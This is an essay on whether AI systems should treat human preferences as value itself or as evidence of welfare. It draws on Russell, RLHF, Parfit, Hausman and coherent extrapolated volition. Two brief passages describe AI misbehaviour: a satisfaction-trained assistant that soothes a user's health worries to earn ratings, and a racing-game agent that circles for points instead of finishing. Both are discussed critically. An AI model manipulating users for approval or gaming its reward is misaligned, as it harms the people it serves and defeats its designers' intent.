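# Should AI Treat Human Preferences as Evidence About Value or as Value Itself?

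## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that acts for people needs an objective, meaning a standard for success. Most designers base that objective on human preferences. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which designers can infer from evidence such as what people click on a video site or which of two chatbot answers they rate higher. Satisfying these preferences might itself be the goal, in which case a system that satisfies them has succeeded. Or preferences might be fallible evidence of something else, such as the person's welfare, in which case a system could satisfy all of them and still fail the person.

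Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case where the two readings give different answers. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

If the assistant's goal is to satisfy Alice's latest request, it orders the food. Her new instruction has replaced the old one, and the assistant has nothing more to find out.

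If both requests are evidence, the assistant has to work out what explains the pair. Alice may be tempted. She foresaw evenings like this one, which is presumably why she gave the first instruction. Her beliefs may have changed, for example because her doctor has told her the diet makes no difference. Or she may care less about her health than she used to. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the assistant starts with a 10% chance that Alice has really changed her mind, and otherwise takes her to be tempted. A tempted Alice asks for fast food on 60% of evenings, a changed Alice on 90%. The request alone then raises the chance of a real change only to about 14%, so the assistant has good reason to check before ordering. Now suppose she mentions, while asking, that her doctor has cleared her. If a changed Alice would say so half the time and a tempted Alice one time in fifty, the chance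 rises to about 81%. The remark would make no difference to an assistant that just obeys the latest request, because it would have ordered anyway.

In the second half of the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health earned more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice eats badly without guilt and ends up truly satisfied. If her satisfaction is the goal, the assistant has succeeded. But her satisfaction is very weak evidence that the food is good for her, since the assistant would have produced it either way. Some accounts of welfare hold that contentment is itself what is good for a person, and on those accounts Alice has at least gained something. Carroll and colleagues use the case mainly to ask whether the initial or the final Alice should have authority,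 a problem that arises whether her satisfaction is treated as the goal or as evidence.

### Two inferences

Concluding that a burger is good for Alice because she ordered it takes two inferences, though they are easy to mistake for one. We first infer her preference from her behavior, concluding that she prefers the burger to the salad because she ordered it. We then infer value from that preference, concluding that the burger is better for her.

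Inferences from behavior to preference and from preference to value fail for different reasons. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose, when the player wanted to win and the move was bad evidence of that preference. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) collects cases in which people prefer things that harm them because they do not know the consequences, suffer from addiction, discount the future steeply, or want to hurt themselves. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had so few opportunities that they have reconciled themselves to deprivation and want little. A machine could identify such a person's preferences correctly and would still find only modest wants.

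The remedies also differ. More data and a better psychology of mistakes will help with the chess player, but not with the person who has learned to want little. For that person, a designer needs some account of what is good for people, and Gabriel argues that no body of data about what people do or believe can supply one by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether this second stage involves any gap between what people prefer and what is good for them. On the satisfaction view there is none, because getting what one prefers, or would prefer if informed, is what makes a life go well. On the evidential view there can be a gap, because preferences indicate what is good for a person without making it good.

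Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, words his proposal so that human preferences are the machine's objective and human behavior is evidence about them. His view can be mistaken for the evidential one because he argues that machines should be uncertain about their objective and learn about it from what people do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences"; the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Behavior includes what people say. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that requests are "just another kind of behavior" and that AI researchers had wrongly taken them to define the machine's objective.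 If someone asks for coffee at a desert gas station that has none, the machine should offer tea rather than set off for the nearest town, 250 miles away.

For Russell, then, Alice's two requests are evidence of what she prefers, and the machine serves those preferences. Inferring her preferences from her requests is uncertain and needs care, but Russell does not ask the machine to infer what is valuable from what she prefers.

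This gives less weight to Alice's order of a burger than it may seem to, because Russell uses "preference" broadly. In *If We Succeed* he defines human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", that is, rankings of entire ways the future could go, with probabilities attached. A passage of *Human Compatible*, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, describes machines learning to predict which life each person would prefer. Russell explains there that he avoids the word "values" because readers associate it with morality, and he wants the economist's sense, which also covers preferences about pizza. Alice may well prefer the healthy life when asked to choose between lives rather than dinners, and Russell's machine would then hesitate over her order much as a machine concerned with her welfare would. He also grants that people do not fully know their own preferences.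 He has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know whether he would like it.

Russell's position and the evidential view will therefore often lead to the same recommendations in practice. They differ if Alice knows everything relevant, thinks about her life as a whole, and still ranks the worse life first. Russell's machine would act on that ranking. On the evidential view, the machine could still be uncertain about which life is better, even after it had learned her preferences completely.

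### Kinds of preference, and the parts of an objective

A stated preference is one the person reports, in a survey answer or an instruction, as Alice does in both of her requests. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what she does, such as buying burgers last month. An informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. All three can differ for the same dinner.

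Revealed preferences appeal to engineers because the data already exist. The idea comes from economics, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it promises to let an observer derive people's preferences directly from their choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but they can't be observed. A designer has to apply some corrective filter to people's actual choices, and Gabriel points out that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. He adds that a person with full information and flawless means-end reasoning can still prefer something harmful.

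It helps to keep the data apart from the thing they are about. A signal is any observed datum about preferences: a click, a rating, a choice, a sentence. The target is whatever the system ought to serve, which signals may show imperfectly. Between the two stands the machinery of training. A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, the standard aim is to find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

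$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ is the horizon. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes.

Changing the horizon can reverse a decision even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose that ordering fast food earns the assistant 5 points tonight but loses it 1 point on each later evening, because Alice feels unwell and rates it lower, while declining earns 2 points tonight and has no later effect. With a horizon of one evening, ordering wins by 5 to 2. With a horizon of five evenings, ordering earns only 5 − 4 = 1, so declining wins. The formula also uses the same $R$ at every step, which assumes that the way Alice evaluates things doesn't change. Carroll and colleagues set out to relax that assumption.

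### Training from human feedback

Chatbot developers rarely write $R$ by hand. They learn it, usually by some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes three steps.

First, people compare outputs. A language model receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a rater picks the better one by whatever criterion the researchers have set, for instance helpfulness. Then the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a reward function learned from human judgments, here a program that takes a response and returns a score. The usual assumption is that a rater picks response A over response B with probability

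$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Fitting consists of adjusting the scores until the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, with the reward model standing in for the raters.

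The procedure makes both inferences. Fitting the reward model means inferring preference from behavior, using an explicit but crude theory of how raters err. The last step treats a high score as success, so it infers value from preference without any theory. No variable in the procedure represents whether a response did anyone good. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that the method treats feedback uniformly, whether a choice reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

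The raters are usually not the users, either. Ouyang and colleagues, who used the method in 2022 to make OpenAI's GPT-3 follow instructions, wrote that it aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly, but it still relies on the second inference.

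### What researchers assume by default

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on "value alignment", the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences served as a stand-in for values in 82% of the papers, while principles, such as abstract ideals or declarations of rights, served as the basis in 9%. Some form of utility maximization, meaning the pursuit of the highest total on a single scale of desirability, appeared in 87%, and 53% treated values as static.

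Smart and colleagues began with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. Papers that cite the founding work on learning from preferences will tend to use that approach, so the 82% and the 87% probably overstate how common it is in alignment research at large. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising because training from human feedback has utility maximization built in. The sample also ends in 2024, and the field changes quickly.

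Two of the co-authors annotated each paper, and the text reports that their answers agreed around 85% of the time overall. But the fifteen rows of question-by-question figures vary a lot and average about 70%, which does not support the overall figure.

| Question | Headline result | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.47 |
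| Uses utility maximization? | 87% yes | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Defines value? | 79% no | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding about preferences is fairly reliable. The percentage for static values is nearly worthless, since the annotators agreed on barely half the papers. Even without a survey, the formula above is enough to establish that common training methods assume a fixed reward function. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three answers, and they do not claim to have built an objective instrument.

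Even the solid figure doesn't show what researchers believe about value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the default approach "preferentist" and include in it the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. But a researcher who uses preferences in place of values might hold the satisfaction view, might think preferences are a rough proxy but the best one available, or might never have considered the question. Burns and colleagues, in one of the sampled papers, openly set the question aside under the heading "No need to solve human values." All of these researchers could run the same training on the same comparisons and get the same model. Their disagreement would show only if well-informed users kept rating the model highly while their lives got worse. The researcher who considered preferences a proxy would then look for a fault in the reward function, while the one who held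 the satisfaction view would ask in what sense the users' lives had got worse.

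## Deciding whether preferences make things good or only indicate it

Whether people's lives can get worse while they get everything they prefer depends on what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted the possible answers into three groups, and most philosophers still use his division. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. The satisfaction view is one of the desire theories.

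The three groups often agree about what is good for people but disagree about why. For example, almost nobody wants to be deceived. Parfit explains that, on a desire theory, deception is bad for you because you don't want it. Objective list theorists think you don't want it because it is bad for you. Even if they are right, your wish not to be deceived is a good sign that deception is bad, and the evidential view requires only that.

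In this debate, a preference is satisfied if the preferred thing happens. As Fumagalli points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), the person need not feel satisfied. If Alice wants her friends to be honest with her and they are, her preference is satisfied even if she suspects them of lying.

### The case for the satisfaction view

On the actual-preference version of the view, the preferences that count are those the person has when she chooses. On the informed version, which Fumagalli defends, only her informed preferences count, and they must be reasonably consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, for example, shouldn't prefer juice to tea. A third, "ideal" version requires complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. On both the informed and ideal versions, what matters is what a better-informed Alice would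 want for the actual Alice. For example, an Alice who knew every recipe by heart would have no use for a cookbook, but she would want the actual Alice to have one.

One argument for the satisfaction view is that it judges each life from the standpoint of the person living it. Parfit, borrowing an example from the philosopher James Griffin, notes that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A hedonist, who counts only how pleasant an experience is, has to say that Freud chose the worse state. On the satisfaction view, his life went better because it went the way he preferred.

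The other argument is that if welfare is getting what one prefers, nobody else has to decide what is good for Freud. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, describes how this view allowed mainstream economists to let individuals determine what makes them better or worse off. Thoma (2020) adds that inferring preferences from observed choices shows humility about other people's interests.

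Humility is a good reason to ask people what they want, but it doesn't show that wanting something makes it good. A doctor who trusts patients' reports of back pain isn't assuming that the reports create the pain. Someone who thinks preferences are only evidence of value can be just as humble, because people usually know more about their own good than anyone else does.

Both arguments also lose some force when we move from actual to informed preferences, because somebody has to decide which corrections to make. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists for assuming that each error-prone person contains a consistent, rational chooser whose preferences can be uncovered. Fumagalli replies that the informed version needs no such agent. He points to a rule by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is better for a person than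 another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If Alice always takes soup over fries, soup is better for her. If she takes the fries only when they head the menu, the rule doesn't rank the two, unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about what was on offer. The rule avoids the inner agent, but Bernheim concedes that it may settle little where people's choices are pervasively inconsistent.

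### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2004) gives the example of Richard, who really wants Mexican food and eats at a neighborhood dive, not knowing that the salsa is full of salmonella. He dies two days later. He got what he wanted, and it was obviously bad for him.

A defender of actual preferences can answer that the meal frustrated Richard's other preferences, including his preference for staying alive. Fumagalli credits this reply to the philosopher Chris Heathwood. The reply works here because Richard's wish to live outweighs his wish for salsa. A defender of informed preferences can answer more directly that Richard would not have wanted the salsa if he had known what was in it.

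Requiring complete information seems too much. Fumagalli quotes the philosopher Don Loeb, who argues that someone's fully informed counterpart would be so different from him that it is hard to see how the counterpart's wishes could bear on his good. Partly for reasons like this, Fumagalli gives up the ideal version and lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice. That is sensible in Richard's case, where one fact about the kitchen is enough, but it is much less clear how much someone would need to know when choosing a career.

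The information also has to leave out facts about what is good for the person. Parfit notes that such desire theories appeal only to what people would prefer given the non-evaluative facts. If we told Richard which life was best for him and then asked what he wanted, his answer could not explain what made that life best.

### Preferences about strangers

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. If every satisfied preference makes a life go better, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Giving him more information wouldn't change this, since his wish wasn't based on a mistake.

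His remedy, which he calls the Success Theory, is to count only preferences about one's own life. This is harder to apply than it sounds. Parfit describes an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory implies that this isn't bad for the exile, because his wish for his children to live well was about their lives. But if their lives go badly because of how he raised them, the theory implies that this is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't.

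In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want most things for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though the desire is about the team. Heathwood, who defends a desire theory himself, says the problem has no generally accepted solution.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send money every month to a clinic abroad. The assistant may be right to send it. But a designer who adds up satisfied requests and reports the total as "user welfare" would count each payment as a benefit to Alice, even though some of her requests were never meant to benefit her.

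### Preferences shrunk to fit deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, the social theorist Jon Elster asked why we should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants when the arrangement has shaped those wants. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk in this way "adaptive preferences". Elster distinguished them from the wants of someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox does not choose his change of taste.

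Sen's examples of people reconciled to deprivation include a beggar, a landless laborer and a subjugated housewife, who might all judge that their lives are going well. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, the women did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested and asked for clean water.

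The informed version handles Nussbaum's example well, because the women wanted more once they got the information they had lacked. But some people know exactly how others live and have stopped wanting that life for themselves because wanting it hurt. Elster objects to how such preferences form, and Fumagalli says that the conditions on informed preferences do not concern the psychological process that formed them. He responds to adaptation only in general terms, noting that a person's informed preferences can differ from her actual ones.

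Parfit's appendix contains a better reply, though he offers it for another purpose. He argues that when we compare two lives, we should look at the preferences the person would have in each and how strong they would be. Suppose someone is mildly content with a life of deprivation, but would have had much stronger preferences, and satisfied them, in a life with schooling and money of her own. That other life would have been better for her, however content she is now. The defender can then criticize deprivation without consulting a list of goods. But the reply fails for someone whose few remaining wants are very strong and always met. It also implies that we can benefit people by giving them new wants.

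### Preferences created in order to be satisfied

Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he supplies as many as you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. You would rather not be addicted, and you continue to regret it mildly.

If we add up all your satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones, the injection has made your life better. Suppose, for illustration, that each morning's desire has strength 10 and your regret has strength 3. Each day then adds 7 to the total, so the longer you remain an addict, the better your life has gone, which Parfit thinks can't be right.

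Parfit shows that we can't fix this by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in severe pain strongly wants it to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If the desire doesn't count, then on this view the pain isn't bad for her. Parfit instead proposes counting only "global" preferences, which are about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about all of it. If you have a global preference against being addicted, your morning cravings don't count, because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

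Heathwood rejects both the repair and the example. He argues that when you take this morning's injection, you are presumably considering that injection as a whole, so it is hard to see why your desire for it isn't global too. He also doubts that the case is possible. You are supposed to feel no pleasure, even though you strongly want the injection, know you are getting it, and go on wanting it while it happens. But on Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. If the injection is pleasant after all, the drug resembles morning coffee, and Heathwood sees nothing bad in a harmless craving that you can always satisfy. This makes the case much less disturbing, but perhaps only because he has put back the pleasure, which a hedonist would also count as good.

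Heathwood has a harder example, the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back or see your family again. A pill will gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one, and you will end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed. Counting only global preferences no longer helps much, because the pill changes those too. Heathwood says he would refuse the offer, though he accepts that the new life would be better for him. He explains the refusal by denying that a rational person must always choose what is best for himself.

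That position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback for anyone designing an AI system, because a system that served welfare in this sense could succeed by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Cost-benefit analysis measures people's welfare by how much they would pay for things. But people do not always want what is in their own interest, and even when they try to, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson concluded that welfare is not preference satisfaction. They argued that economists could still use preferences, because they need them only as evidence of welfare. If people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests, "their preferences will be reliable indicators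 of what is good for them".

Hausman's later version treats true beliefs about the available options as a separate assumption. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes how each assumption can fail. Someone may drink water laced with arsenic because she doesn't know what arsenic is. A mildly hungry person may give a sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing that he himself will stay hungry. A smoker may correctly judge that smoking is bad for her but continue out of weakness of will. All three act on a preference, but their choices are not good evidence about their own welfare.

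Most of the earlier examples are easier to handle on this view. Richard's order is poor evidence because he was wrong about the salsa. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery is no evidence about Parfit's welfare, because he wasn't thinking of his own interests. We don't have to work out which desires are really about one's own life. We can also give different weight to different preferences of a deprived person. A landless laborer may judge very well which of two jobs is better for him, so his choice between them is good evidence, but his remark that life is fine is much weaker evidence that he lacks nothing.

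The Brand-New Life is still awkward for the view that preferences are evidence of value. After taking the pill, you care about your own interests, and you may judge your new career as shrewdly as you judged the old one. Neither condition depends on where a preference came from. Someone who thinks the pill made your preferences unreliable evidence has to explain why the new you is a bad judge, which requires saying something about what you are misjudging.

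In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy a preference when the conditions fail. A defender of actual preferences would find that hard to accept, since on their view satisfying a preference is itself a benefit.

### Whether evidence needs a theory

Sarch (2015) objects in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that preferences might be evidence of welfare but not good enough evidence to act on. Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable, or are in some other sense the best evidence we have.

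Suppose that preferences only indicate what is good for people, and that they indicate the better of two options 60% of the time. Suppose also that some health measure does so 70% of the time, and that the two err independently. Preferences are then right and the health measure wrong in 18% of cases (0.6 × 0.3), while the reverse happens in 28% (0.4 × 0.7). So when they disagree, preferences are right only about 39% of the time, and we would do better to follow the health measure. The 60% and 70% figures are invented, and to replace them with real ones we would need cases in which we already knew which option was better for the person.

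Hausman answers that in many cases we do know this, without any philosophical theory. It is a platitude that enjoyment contributes to welfare and that illness reduces it. We can use such platitudes to check whether people are judging well, and then trust their choices in similar cases where no platitude applies. Hersch, also in 2015, accepts this for the sake of argument but objects that it supports other measures equally well. It is also a platitude that people are often good judges of how satisfied they are with their lives, so satisfaction surveys qualify as evidence too. If the measures conflict, Hausman's account gives us no way to decide which to believe.

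Preferences can conflict with moment-by-moment measures of well-being. Hersch cites a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman in which patients' preferences had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but correlated at 0.67 with an average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients would therefore prefer a longer procedure if it tapered off gently, even though their discomfort, added up moment by moment, would be greater. Whether the longer procedure is better for them depends on which measure is used. Hersch concludes that policy-makers in this position must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on merely practical grounds, or give up trying to promote well-being through policy.

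In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) argues that economists should not switch from preferences to happiness, because happiness is too ambiguous a notion and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious. But the second reason is a claim about what welfare isn't, so it answers Hersch by supplying part of a theory of welfare.

I think we can sometimes call preferences evidence of welfare without a theory of welfare, just as people used thermometers before physicists could explain heat. They checked thermometers against one another and against obvious cases such as ice and boiling water. We can use platitudes about welfare to check preferences in the same way. Nobody needs a theory to know that Richard's order was bad evidence. But we can't rely on such checks where the leading theories disagree, as they do about the Brand-New Life and perhaps the colonoscopy.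 In those cases, a designer can't act on the claim that a preference is evidence without knowing at least roughly what it is evidence of.

### The 2025 defense of informed preferences

Fumagalli argues against the evidential view that it is hard to establish that preferences are reliable evidence without relying on some theory of welfare, and that the conditions for trusting them hold only in a limited range of cases. Hausman, who defends the view, acknowledges that these conditions are often not all met. The informed-preference view at least includes an account of what welfare is.

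Critics of the informed version say that no condition placed on a preference can enable it to make its object good. Fumagalli first replies that the informed version can allow many goods. Friendship may be good for Alice in itself, and the defender claims only that her informed preference explains why it is good for her. Fumagalli also argues that satisfying informed, consistent preferences tends to bring higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". People with circular preferences, for example, may pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with what they had at the start, minus the money.

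This second argument supports the evidential view at least as much. If payoffs are progress toward the person's own goals, then information and consistency help her get what she already wants, which few people deny. If payoffs are welfare measured in some other way, informed preferences are again good evidence of it.

The harder cases for the informed version involve people who are already well informed. Parfit borrows one from John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's telling, the man knows that he could make great progress in an especially useful part of applied mathematics, but he still prefers counting grass. On the informed version, that could be the better life for him.

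Fumagalli's general reply to contested cases is that most cases aren't contested, and that other theories of welfare have contested cases too. Both points are true, but informed preferences and welfare go together in the uncontested cases, as both views predict, so only the contested cases can help us decide between the two views. Parfit considers a similar defense, that in real life people's informed preferences would never diverge from what is good for them, and finds it inadequate. Someone who admits that the grass counter's preference might be bad for him has given up the claim that informed preferences make things good, and can claim only that they are very reliable evidence.

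Fumagalli's defense shows that informed preferences are usable in many practical cases, and that their critics often treat a few strange examples as typical. But it doesn't show that welfare consists in satisfying such preferences, and on that point the objections look stronger to me than the replies.

### What a designer commits to

A designer who adopts the actual-preference version has to find out what people prefer and decide which of those preferences are about their own lives. After that, the system has no further facts about their good to get wrong. The informed version adds corrections, which someone has to choose, and then accepts whatever preferences result. Under the evidential view, the designer has to ask whether the person behind each signal knew the relevant facts, was thinking of her own interests and was judging well. The designer also needs another indicator of welfare to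 check preferences against, and a rough account of welfare for when the indicators conflict.

A designer can hold the evidential view without having to overrule people. Hersch mentions respect for autonomy as a reason to rely on preferences that doesn't depend on how well they measure welfare. An assistant built on the evidential view can therefore send Alice's money to the clinic because the money is hers to give.

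Suppose Richard asks an assistant to book a table at the dive, and the assistant has seen an inspection report. On both views, it should show him the report and suggest somewhere else. On the informed satisfaction view, this is because he would prefer another restaurant if he knew about the salsa. On the evidential view, it is because his request reveals little about what is good for him when he doesn't know about the salsa.

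The informed satisfaction view and the evidential view can disagree about the grass counter, who would rather count blades of grass than do mathematics. Suppose he has tried mathematics for a year, understands what he would be giving up, and asks the assistant which life would be better for him. An assistant built on the informed satisfaction view should answer that counting grass would be, and once it is sure of his ranking it has nothing more to find out. An assistant built on the evidential view should also ask whether he is lonely, how he felt during the year of mathematics, and how similar choices have turned out for other people. It might then recommend mathematics, depending on the account of welfare its designer gave it. If happiness is all that matters on that account, he is doing well as long as counting grass makes him happy.

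## Deciding what preferences would be evidence of

Before an assistant can treat the grass counter's preferences as evidence, its designer has to decide what they are evidence of. Welfare is the obvious answer. Researchers have also proposed what people would want after long reflection, the standards of the AI's job, and the reasons behind people's choices. This choice affects which data the designer collects and who can tell when the system is wrong.

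We can compare these proposals using a harder request than dinner. Daniel lives in a democracy, where he is likely to fall into poverty. He has an offer of a secure job in a country that allows no political freedom, but his father, who relies on him, would stay behind. Daniel tells his AI assistant to accept the offer. The choice between freedom with poverty and security without freedom comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues; Daniel and the other details are invented.

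### Six things an assistant could serve

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* lists six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

An assistant that follows Daniel's instructions sends the acceptance. Gabriel worries that an AI with this target would take instructions too literally. For example, an AI trained to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race. An assistant that serves Daniel's intentions reads the contract first, notices that the salary is half what he had mentioned, and checks with him.

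If the target is Daniel's revealed preferences, the assistant looks at what he has done. He has turned down two jobs in other cities and spends his weekends on a local election campaign, so perhaps he would rather stay. But behavior reveals little about situations a person rarely faces, and Daniel has never emigrated. If the target is his informed preferences, the assistant considers what he would want if he knew that the employer keeps foreign workers' passports, a fact he is unaware of.

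Daniel's interests are what is best for him "objectively speaking", whether or not he would want it. Values concern what the assistant morally ought to do, as Daniel or his society defines that, so his father's needs count too.

An AI system can record a person's instructions and behavior, and it can usually confirm their intentions by asking. The evidential view treats all three as signals of something else, which might be the person's informed preferences, interests or values. The proposals for AI mostly develop one of these.

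### Welfare

A designer who chooses interests has to say what they include. Gabriel mentions health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and thinks people disagree much less about such a list than about which aims are rational. Besides Daniel's preferences, the designer can use research on what makes lives go well. For the job, the assistant could look up whether earlier recruits kept their savings, made friends, or tried to leave and couldn't.

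This makes mistakes relatively easy to find. If the assistant predicts that Daniel will do well abroad but he ends up ill and alone, he and his doctor can both see that the prediction was wrong.

But the list includes both security and autonomy without weighting them, and the job gives Daniel more of one and less of the other. The designer must either supply the weights or ask Daniel for his. If she asks, his preferences partly determine the answer they were supposed to be evidence of. Gabriel also points out that an action such as stealing may be in my interest even though I'm not entitled to do it. He therefore treats human interests as a rough limit on what AI should do rather than a complete target.

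### What people would want after reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, sets the target as what people would wish for under better conditions. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose with better knowledge.

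Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone alive. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI acts only where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky says three things make the prediction less trustworthy. "Spread" means that the person could reach many different conclusions on reflection. "Muddle" means that their wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Choosing box B is a very short distance from the present Fred, who would agree at once.

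Under this proposal, the AI's prediction starts from a person's preferences and also uses the facts he lacks, a model of how he thinks, and the arguments that might persuade him. This is difficult, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, warns against trying it with the first very capable AI. It also explains what to do where people's improved wishes still differ. If nearly everyone would want to survive but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

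Fred's case is easy because he has one clear wish and lacks one fact. Daniel's wishes conflict, and reflection would have to settle the conflict. Suppose he spent a year among political exiles, then a year among bankrupt families, and finally wanted to stay. If he had met the families first, he might have wanted to go, even with the same information. To decide which Daniel counts, the designer needs a rule for how reflection should proceed. The present Daniel could choose the rule, but he may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. The designer could use the rule he would choose after reflecting properly, but she would already have to know what proper reflection is. Giving him every relevant fact at once would avoid the problem of order but bring back Loeb's objection to fully informed counterparts.

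The difficulty is less serious if reflection only helps us find out what is good for Daniel. The two Daniels then disagree about a fact, and we can ask which method of reflection has a better record where we can check the answers. If his reflective wishes are what makes a life good for him, there is no further fact for either Daniel to get wrong. Yudkowsky is closer to this second position, since he proposes to take the reply he would give after such growth and "call it the right answer". Where the predictions diverge, he wants the AI to leave the options open until people decide for themselves.

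Correcting a mistake is also awkward. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the future it recommends, and are horrified that it has no glorious deaths in battle. If they can veto the result, they may reject a better morality than their own, but if they refuse to look, a programming error could destroy them. One suggestion is to let a single person inspect the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That limits the temptation to edit it but doesn't help the inspector tell an error from an improvement.

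### Why one number loses information

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. A ranking leaves out the person's reasons, which draw on ideas such as health, beauty or honesty. They conclude that a system needs those reasons to predict what someone would want in a new situation. For example, two tenants might both score an apartment 7 out of 10, one for the light and the other for the low rent. Someone who knows only the scores can't predict which tenant will leave when the rent goes up.

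Sometimes a person can't finish weighing the options. Suppose Daniel has thought hard and prefers neither staying nor going. If a single number measures how much he favors each option, the two numbers must be equal, since he would prefer the option with the higher one. Now the employer adds a $500 bonus for going. Going with the bonus is better than going without it, so its number must be higher than the number for staying, and Daniel should prefer to go. But he is as torn as before, as most people would be, so no set of single numbers fits his preferences.

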